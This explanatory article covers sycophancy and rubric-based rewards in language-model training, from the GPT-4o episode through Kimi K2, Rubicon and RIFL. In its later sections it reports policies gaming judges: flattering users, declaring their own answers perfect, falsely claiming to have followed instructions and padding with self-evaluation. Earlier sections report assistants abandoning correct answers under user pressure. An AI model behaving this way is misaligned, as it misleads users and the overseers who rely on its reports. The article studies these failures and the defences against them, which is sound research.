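They also derived a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above the starting model's level. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one score and all correcting answers earn another, the penalty equals the difference between the two scores. Using it requires a detector that recognises agreement, even when an answer only implies it, and the policy could learn to exploit the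 detector's mistakes.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Preference training isn't the only possible source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models to find where sycophancy originates. The versions ranged from base models, which have had only their initial training on text, to finished assistants. The tests used multiple-choice questions and two kinds of pressure.

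In the first test, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and the shift was larger when the prompt attributed the claim to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources, so models seem to start deferring to claims in the prompt during pretraining.

In the second test, the model answered first and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

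This habit of backing down came from later training, but not necessarily from training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 models, it was strongest after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and training on preference pairs then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it increased at both stages. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model lavishly praises a bad business plan. Still, the results give reason to doubt that removing a biased preference reward would remove sycophancy.

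Yao and colleagues also found a problem with the usual measure of sycophancy, which is how often a model changes its answer. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its preference by more than the original answer's lead. Later training made those leads two to twenty times larger, so a finished assistant could change its answers less often than its base model while giving the user's opinion just as much weight.

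### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates on volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI had earlier said it would revise its use of feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

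The next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating than GPT-4o. OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The company therefore appears to measure sycophancy now, as it promised. Outside researchers have found that GPT-5.2 responded more safely than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Those studies are more relevant to the safety of vulnerable users than to everyday flattery.

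Small shifts towards the user's opinion may persist. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and got the reply "I agree with part of that". The opposite claim, in a new conversation, got "Broadly, yes". A single informal trial can't show how common this is, and formal results are hard to compare. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways in which studies measure sycophancy, and found that current research does not test how people perceive the answers.

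Some users disliked the change and said GPT-5 felt colder. After many complaints, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers and kept it in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, as Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026) reports. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

It is less clear whether testers' doubts would now stop a release that users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI tracks whether people return to ChatGPT, a measure on which HH had done well. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company tracks this because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

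## Rubrics as Rewards: a checklist for each prompt

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer but not why, so a model trained on thumbs-ups has to infer the reasons. A rubric lists those reasons in advance. But every prompt needs its own rubric, and a training run uses thousands of prompts, far more than most developers can pay experts to cover. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had a language model write the rubrics instead.

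### Writing a rubric from a reference answer

The model that writes the rubric receives the question and a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's opinion. It is instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, each self-contained so that a reader without medical training could check it. Each criterion is labeled *essential* (a critical fact or safety check), *important* (key reasoning or completeness), *optional* (a helpful extra) or *pitfall* (a common mistake). GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions in this way, and OpenAI's o3-mini did the same for a similar number of science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, near the bottom of the permitted range.

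One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric's two essential criteria are applying the formula and recommending about 150. A judge can check the second without understanding acidosis. Other criteria include explaining why the first dose is only partial, showing the calculation and using the patient's test results.

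Mistakes in the data can end up in the rubric. One chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, which is probably a garbled "emulsifiers". An important criterion in the rubric requires an explanation of how immulcifiers work, so an answer might lose marks for pointing out that there is no such thing. The reference answer is one sentence, stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. It directly supports only one criterion, so o3-mini must have based the rest on the question and its own knowledge.

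### Explicit and implicit scoring

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In *explicit* scoring, as in the warfarin example, the reward is a weighted average of the judge's verdicts on the criteria:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. The researchers weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, for example "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

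A rubric with one criterion of each kind has a total weight of 2.9 and gives these rewards:

| Criteria the answer fails | Weight earned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| Optional | 2.6 | 0.90 |
| Important | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Pitfall | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Essential | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| All except the essential one | 1.0 | 0.34 |

The instructions for writing medical rubrics define an essential criterion as one without which the answer is invalid. But an answer that fails only this criterion scores 0.66, almost twice as much as an answer that meets only this criterion, because a weighted sum lets an answer make up for any failure by doing well elsewhere. For the essential criterion to outweigh the other three combined, its weight would have to exceed their total of 1.9, and every added criterion would raise that threshold. With the average mix of categories in the medical dataset, the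 total weight is about 5.6, so failing one essential criterion lowers the score by only 0.18.

A developer could give zero to every answer that fails an essential criterion, but early in training, all the rollouts for a hard question may fail it. The policy would then learn nothing from that question because every rollout would get the same score. Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from, but it can also reinforce an answer that is thorough but wrong.

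In *implicit* scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10. The judge can treat a missing essential point as fatal but doesn't have to. This takes one call to the judge instead of one per criterion, but the grade doesn't show which criteria the answer met. Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall with implicit scoring, and they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

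### What the rubrics added

Rubrics as Rewards trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini to score 16 rollouts per prompt. The most informative comparison used HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics could be compared with synthetic ones. Policies were trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric-trained policies in this table were trained with implicit scoring.

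| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Single grade | 23.9% |
| Single grade, with the judge shown a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points to the score from a single grade. A rubric written without a reference added 8.1, and a rubric written from one added 12.0. The benefits overlap, presumably because a reference answer and a rubric both show the judge what a good answer contains.

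Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperforms a grade based on a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. They also report scores of 35.9% and 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up in two comparisons, so gaps of about a point probably mean little. Synthetic rubrics written from references seem to have worked about as well as the physicians' own.

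Access to a reference mattered more than which model wrote the rubric. Without references, policies trained on rubrics from six models scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. GPT-4o's rubrics produced the highest score, but those from a 7B Qwen model still produced 31.9%. When o3-mini wrote rubrics with references, the score rose from 32.4% to 35.9%.

The categories mattered less than one might expect from the scoring formula. Using only essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the pitfalls made no difference. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it has to predict the policy's mistakes.

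A *generic* rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Its four equally weighted criteria were whether the answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful. To assess correctness on the bicarbonate question, the judge needs the right dose, which a rubric written for that question would have included. Four equal criteria also allow only five possible scores, so many of the 16 rollouts are likely to tie.

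In Gunjal and colleagues' test with approved and altered answers, rubrics improved the accuracy of judges of every size, and the smallest improved most. The same reasoning explains this, since a large judge may be able to identify the right dose without a rubric, while a small one may only be able to check for a figure the rubric supplies. The test may overstate the benefit of rubrics written from references, because the approved answers seem to have been the references too.

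"Rubrics as Rewards" also compares policies trained with different judges. With a 7B Qwen judge, the policy's score rose from 22.0% with single grades to 26.7% with rubrics. The gains were smaller with a 14B judge (24.9% to 25.0%), a 32B judge (25.4% to 26.2%) and GPT-4o mini (25.3% to 27.9%). The policy gained most with the smallest judge, but the gains did not shrink steadily as judge size increased.

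GPT-4o mini scored answers both during training and in the main evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have looked better than it was. Later experiments with stronger reference judges found such exploitation. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides a check that doesn't depend on the judge. Policies trained on science questions with implicit rubric scoring did up to 7% better on it, in relative terms, than policies trained on single grades, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

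### How well graders agree with physicians

HealthBench also provides evidence on whether a model can apply a rubric as a doctor would. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer might earn 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets. OpenAI compared the model's decisions with physicians' decisions on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations.

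Simple agreement would be misleading here because 77% of the 60,896 physician judgements in the comparison data are "met" (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*), so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. HealthBench instead uses *macro-F1*, which gives "met" and "not met" equal importance (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each verdict has its own F1 score, which combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict and how many of the cases that deserve it the grader finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.44.

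GPT-4.1's macro-F1 is 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 randomly chosen examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 against physicians and 0.681 for physicians against each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, reports a smaller check on 52 cases. Its English-language graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The two checks used different graders and cases, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a good grader agrees with physicians about as much as physicians agree with each other, or slightly less.

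That is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, and the two physicians in the Japanese project disagreed on 25.6% of the items they both marked. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Disagreement was more than twice as likely when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no more likely when the medicine itself was uncertain. Clearer prompts might therefore help a little, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

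Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the study measured an answer's quality by the physicians' own verdicts. The pattern could still matter for training, because rollouts for one prompt come from the same policy and are often similar in quality. Their ranking may therefore depend on the borderline decisions that physicians find hardest.

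### When a rubric makes the judge worse

A grader could apply every criterion correctly and still prefer the worse answer if the rubric contained the wrong criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that this is a serious risk. The researchers, at Meta, had a model write a rubric from the prompt alone and then use it to choose between two answers. They tested this on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and on PPE, which contains 10,200 pairs that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models.

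| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Shen and colleagues' best method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone reduced the judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points. On JudgeBench, both judges scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. Irrelevant criteria would only pull accuracy towards 50%, so either some criteria favoured the wrong answer or the scoring counted ties as errors. Rubrics written with sample answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, but in three of the four tests the judge was still slightly more accurate without a rubric.

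Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, begins with eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model reads them and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For the warfarin question, most answers would meet "mentions the risks", so the model might replace it with "says that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" and "lists black stools as a warning sign".

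Two filters then remove unsuitable criteria. The first discards any criterion that favours an answer from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over one from GPT-4o. The second discards criteria that largely repeat others. The process stops after 15 rejections, by which time the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The first filter is crude because the weaker model's answer is sometimes better, and the filter then discards criteria that correctly favour it. It may also keep criteria that only describe GPT-4o's style.

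The mathematics behind the method treats criteria as voters. Each one has a signal, which is how strongly it favours the better answer on average, and some noise. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that the rubric chooses the wrong answer is at most e^(−Ξ/2), where

Ξ = (weighted sum of the signals)² ÷ (variance of the weighted noise)

If m criteria have equal signals and independent noise, Ξ is m times as large as it is for one criterion, so errors quickly become less likely as criteria are added. If the criteria are copies of one another, their noise grows as fast as their signal and Ξ does not increase. A criterion that favours the worse answer has a negative signal and reduces the sum. The method therefore splits broad criteria and removes misleading and repetitive ones.

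Ideally, the weights would depend on the signals, but measuring those requires knowing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues use only the correlations between criteria, which they can estimate without knowing this. Suppose three criteria vary equally, two of them have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The method gives the first two a weight of about 0.75 each and the third a weight of 1, which partly corrects for counting the same quality twice. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 73.3% with these weights, 72.4% with weights chosen by a model and 70.0% with equal weights.

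The source of the sample answers made a much bigger difference. Accuracy was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, 60.3% with samples from GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone. Shen and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy with Gemini to seeing another strong model's approach. A simpler explanation may be that many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so a sample from a model that got it right can serve as a reference. That would fit Gunjal and colleagues' finding that references matter more than who writes the rubric.

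Rubrics written without references helped Gunjal and colleagues' policies but hurt Shen and colleagues' judges. One likely reason is that the tests differ. HealthBench rewards answers for covering many points, and a rubric encourages that even if some of its criteria are poor. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, and an answer can cover every expected topic and still get the result wrong. Implicit scoring may also have helped the policies, because a judge that gives an overall grade can discount a bad criterion that a weighted sum would still count.

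*RubricBench* (2026) tested rubric quality more directly by giving the same judges no rubric, one they wrote themselves, or one written by people. The judges did worse with their own rubrics than with the human ones, and using more computation for each judgement did not close the gap.

Shen and colleagues also trained policies on their rubrics, using 4,000 prompts from real conversations. The reward of a 4B Qwen policy rose by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each policy was scored with its own kind of rubric, and narrow criteria probably give low scores at first and leave more room to improve. Results on the hardest HealthBench conversations are better evidence. The same policy gained 16.0 points there for following instructions and 12.5 for completeness, but only 5.5 for accuracy.

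### Learning rubrics from preferences

Developers can use existing preference data to find criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a model a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and ask it what explains the preference. The model writes a rubric of *hard rules*, which come from explicit requirements in the prompt, and *principles*, which are qualities the prompt leaves unstated, such as sound reasoning. It then judges the two answers using the rubric. If it doesn't choose the preferred answer, the researchers discard the rubric.

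This filter removes rubrics that favor the wrong answer but lets many useless ones through. A judge with an irrelevant rubric would pick the preferred answer half the time by chance, and more often if it could recognize that answer without the rubric.

Liu and colleagues used the surviving examples to train two 8B models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses the rubric to choose between two answers. The pair, called Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% on benchmarks for choosing the better answer. A model of the same size without this training, which wrote and applied its own rubrics, averaged 57.7%, and the best competing judge of similar size averaged 61.7%.

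The two Rubric-RM models are trained separately, so the rubric writer gets no feedback on whether its rubrics help the judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) links their training in a system called Rubric-ARM. After an initial stage of imitation, the researchers keep the rubric writer fixed and train the judge, which receives a reward of 1 when its choice matches the human or synthetic preference label, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion. Then they keep the judge fixed and train the rubric writer, which receives 1 when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice. They repeat this cycle with new data.

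The order matters because an untrained judge's verdicts vary unpredictably with the rubric, which would make the writer's rewards noisy. Training both at once would be harder still, since each would have to adapt to changes in the other. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM and 74.0% for the best larger open judge in the comparison, a 32-billion-parameter model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose commercial model, scored 78.5%.

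Rubric-ARM compares answers instead of scoring them one at a time, so it rewards the policy differently. For each prompt, the policy writes one answer by always picking the most probable next word. The judge then compares every rollout with this answer twice, reversing the order the second time. A rollout earns 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one and 0 if it loses both, so a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first gives every rollout 0.5.

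Learned rubrics can inherit the faults of the preferences behind them. For their science and medical data, Liu and colleagues used two preference models, rather than people, to rank several answers, and kept the highest and lowest. If those models rank longer answers higher, the rubric writer may add a criterion that rewards detail. A developer can at least read and delete such a criterion, which isn't possible with a bias in a preference model's weights. Liu and colleagues also describe cases in which rubrics stopped a judge from choosing an overlong answer.

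### Checklists compared with preference models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of judge directly. The researchers created checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. Small models of different sizes first attempted each instruction, producing answers of varying quality. A 72B Qwen model then listed the ways such answers could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The researchers compared 50 of these checklists with ones the model had extracted directly from the instructions. They preferred the checklists based on possible failures 56% of the time and the extracted ones 38%.

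The same 72B model scored answers on each item from 0 to 100. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged 25 scores per item, which made judging the slowest part of the process. Language models are bad at checks such as counting letters, so the model also wrote a short program for each item that code could verify exactly. The researchers averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

The researchers used these scores to choose between pairs of answers, whereas Gunjal and colleagues used scores as rewards. The policy, a 7B Qwen model, wrote two answers to each instruction, and the one with the higher weighted score was treated as better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item and trained the policy on them with Direct Preference Optimization, which updates the policy directly from pairs. They repeated the process with two well-known preference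 models, and with the 72B judge without a checklist. In this table, IFEval mostly tests formatting instructions, while InFoBench tests a broader range of requirements.

| What chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (policy before this training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork preference model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM preference model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
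| 72B judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same judge and the same number of scores per judgement. The judge made the policy worse on both benchmarks without a checklist and better on both with one, although the programs may have contributed some of the gain.

The case against preference models is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Checklists were the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks in the paper, but three of them measure how well a model meets stated requirements, which is also what a checklist measures. On AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation, the policy trained with the Skywork preference model scored highest by a large margin. A developer who mainly wants pleasant everyday answers might do better with a preference model.

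In early experiments with checklists, policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking and added the same item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. The item required the answer to address the request directly, without off-topic material, and in a suitable tone.

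## Kimi K2, Rubicon and RIFL: gaming reported by developers

Developers of larger models have also added criteria in response to reward hacking, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with their checklists. In 2025, Moonshot AI, Ant Group and Meta each reported training a model with language-model judges, and all three adopted a rule against the model claiming in an answer that the answer is good.

### Kimi K2: a model that ranks its own answers

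In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks without checkable answers, such as creative writing and everyday advice. As the *actor*, K2 writes several answers to a prompt. It then acts as the *critic*, comparing the answers two at a time and ranking them.

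The critic uses three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics describe what Moonshot wants from any assistant: clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without unwarranted flattery. The prescriptive rubrics are prohibitions meant to prevent reward hacking. The third set, written by Moonshot's data team, covers particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 can weigh the others against its own assessment of the answer, much as the judge does in Gunjal and colleagues' implicit scoring.

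Language models tend to favour their own writing, but a uniform preference of this kind cancels out when K2 compares answers that it wrote itself. Any false claims that K2 has learned will still bias the comparison, because it will favour answers that repeat them.

To keep the critic accurate, Moonshot continues to train it during reinforcement learning, using tasks that a program can check. For example, if K2 writes two solutions to a maths problem and the program finds that only the first is correct, an update can correct the critic if it preferred the second. Because the solutions come from the current policy, the critic, unlike a fixed preference model, is trained on the kind of text that K2 writes now.

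Moonshot reasons that skill at judging maths and code carries over to advice and fiction. Some of it plausibly does, since a critic trained to reject confident but faulty proofs may also reject confident but faulty medical claims. However, no program can detect when the critic has picked the more flattering of two replies, so this training never directly corrects that error.

To prevent flattery, one prescriptive rubric forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, such as "Good question!" The other forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it fulfilled the request. An answer to the warfarin question that ended with "This reply covers both the risk and the alternatives" would break the second rule, even if the claim were true.

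Moonshot handles prompts with many explicit constraints separately. Code checks requirements such as length, a language model judges the rest, and an additional "hack-check" looks for cases where the model falsely claims to have followed an instruction. The report describes such false claims as something models might make, so it is stronger evidence that Moonshot guarded against them than that K2 made them in training.

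Length is controlled more simply, with a maximum number of tokens for each type of task. The training code cuts off and penalises any answer that exceeds the maximum, so no judge has to recognise the excess. The policy can still pad an answer up to the limit.

Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous. The rubrics reward a single, decisive recommendation and discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", which often add nothing but sometimes express real uncertainty. As a result, K2 may overstate its certainty.

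On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking reflects everything Moonshot did to build K2, however, and voters who like confident answers would not have penalised the side effect.

### Rubicon: a rubric written after the first runs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report exploitation that they observed. Their system, Rubicon, uses a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, each of which applies to a whole dataset, a type of task or a single prompt. People wrote some of them, a Qwen model or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote others, and people and models wrote the rest together by revising each other's drafts. The researchers found no method of writing rubrics that worked everywhere, so they tested each set before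 training with it.

They also divided the training into stages, starting with instructions and constraints and moving on to creative and emotional writing. Strict obedience and free expression can conflict, so training on both at once risks improving one at the expense of the other.

In the early runs, the policy learned to flatter the user and praise its own answers. Both habits are easy ways to get a high score from a judge of subjective qualities. The judge can count a compliment as warmth, and a sentence such as "this reply offers both comfort and practical help" names the qualities being scored. The researchers studied the answers from those runs, wrote a defence rubric that penalises both habits, and added it to the later training.

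The finished model gained an average of 5.2 percentage points across seven benchmarks of open-ended tasks. According to its model card, *Rubicon Preview*, the 30-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 5,000 samples and beat the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on subjective tasks. These gains are substantial for so little data, but they come from the rubrics, the training stages and the defence rubric combined. The results therefore don't show how often the policy would have flattered users, or how it would have scored on the benchmarks, without the defence rubric.

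### RIFL: answers that claim to be perfect

Meta's report is the most detailed of the three and includes some of the exploitative answers. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to make Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model better at following complicated instructions. They called their training method RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning) and built a benchmark, also called AdvancedIF, to test it.

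Human experts wrote the prompts and rubrics for the benchmark's 1,645 conversations. Some prompts contain at least six instructions, some depend on instructions from earlier in the conversation, and others test whether the model follows its system prompt. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion in its rubric.

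Training needed more rubrics than experts could write, so He and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Maverick on several thousand expert rubrics and had it write the rest. They compared the model's rubrics with held-out expert ones, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and extra criteria. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.639 to 0.790.

They trained another copy of Maverick as the judge. Expert annotators first marked answers criterion by criterion and gave a reason for each verdict. The judge learned to imitate these assessments on about 5,000 prompts. It then trained with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with the share of its verdicts that matched the experts' as its reward. This second stage is RLVR, because a program can check whether two yes-or-no verdicts match. The judge's F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after imitation and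 0.728 after reinforcement learning, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

In early experiments, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The judge's prompt may have made this easier. Under that prompt, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and then an overall verdict on whether the answer satisfies all requirements, and the policy's claims closely resemble the overall verdict.

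One test prompt asks for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party, with exactly five exclamation marks. A policy trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote an invitation, claimed it had five exclamation marks, and then rewrote the whole text several times under headings such as "Final rewritten response". The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote one invitation and stopped. This answer is usable, and more pleasant to read without the padding, but it contains ten exclamation marks and capitalises "dragons" in the first paragraph, where the user had asked for it not to be capitalised.

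He and colleagues also added two criteria to every rubric. The answer must be clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and complete, with no cut-off last sentence. In their example, the prompt requests five number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, the policy followed most jokes with a note on the requirements they met, then revised one joke and repeated the full set. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and nothing else of substance.

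The researchers conclude that the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence is qualitative. They give no figures for how often answers contained such claims with and without the criteria. If the run with the original judge included both criteria, as the general set-up implies, they did not stop a weak judge from rewarding the padding in the invitation.

RIFL raised Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%, and its score on MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, from 37.4% to 40.3%. Its score on IFEval, where a program checks the answers, barely changed (89.9% to 90.0%), but had little room to rise. The AdvancedIF gain is fairly credible because o3-mini, which graded the benchmark, did not supply the training reward, although the policy could have exploited a weakness that both judges share.

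### Why the reward formula matters

The effect of a rule against self-praise depends heavily on how the training code combines the judge's verdicts. RIFL gives a reward of 1 if the answer meets every criterion, including the two added ones, and 0 otherwise. The obvious alternative is to reward the share of criteria met.

Suppose a rubric has eight original criteria and the two added ones. An honest answer misses two of the original eight. A second answer has the same faults but also claims to be perfect, which leads the judge to mark all eight as met. The judge still correctly finds that the second answer isn't clean.

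| Answer | Original criteria ticked | Added criteria ticked | Share of criteria | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with two faults | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Same faults, claims perfection | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Honest, without faults | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 1 |

If the reward is the share of criteria met, the false claim still raises it, because the answer meets two more criteria and fails only one that it would otherwise have met. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this, since failing any criterion reduces the reward to zero. A developer who wants partial credit could get the same protection by setting the reward to zero whenever an answer fails an anti-hacking criterion.

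All-or-nothing rewards also widen the gap between perfect and nearly perfect answers. If a judge decides each of ten criteria correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect answer has a 60% chance of earning the reward and an answer with one fault has a 3% chance. If the reward were instead the share of criteria judged as met, the expected rewards would be 0.95 and 0.86. But errors are no longer independent when an answer claims that "all instructions are followed", because the claim pushes every verdict in the same direction. An all-or-nothing reward therefore still needs a criterion that catches such claims.

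He and colleagues compared three reward formulas on AdvancedIF.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Maverick before RIFL) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, which makes sense because the benchmark gives no partial credit. The rest of the comparison is less reliable. The mixed reward's three scores in the last row average 52.8, not 55.7, which would put it below the share-of-criteria reward. Oddly, the share-of-criteria reward produced the best result on earlier instructions but scored well below the untrained model on complex ones.

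An outside experiment suggests that partial credit doesn't always lead to padding. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a 4B Qwen model on 80% of AdvancedIF's 402 single-turn prompts and validating it on the other 81. The model's average rubric score on the validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. The number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. But the run was small, and the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

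### Adding a rule for each exploit

These rules require little extra compute, since the judge is already reading the answer, and a developer can read, debate and delete them. They also transfer between projects. All three teams singled out self-praise, so anyone starting a new training run could include a rule against it from the first step.

The main weakness is that somebody has to notice an exploit before writing a rule against it. A repetitive invitation is easy to spot, but an answer that gets credit for mentioning a drug interaction too vaguely to help the patient looks like an ordinary answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly notes that developers usually write fixed rubrics without guarding against reward hacking in advance, and that rubrics updated during training respond only to what the policy has already done.

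The judge also has to enforce the new rule, and it still has the weaknesses that made the rule necessary. A policy that can no longer write "this is a perfect response" might write "as you asked, here are exactly five jokes", which sounds like ordinary politeness. A stricter rule would catch that sentence too, but it might also penalise useful explanations of how an answer meets an unusual request. K2's overconfidence is the same kind of side effect.

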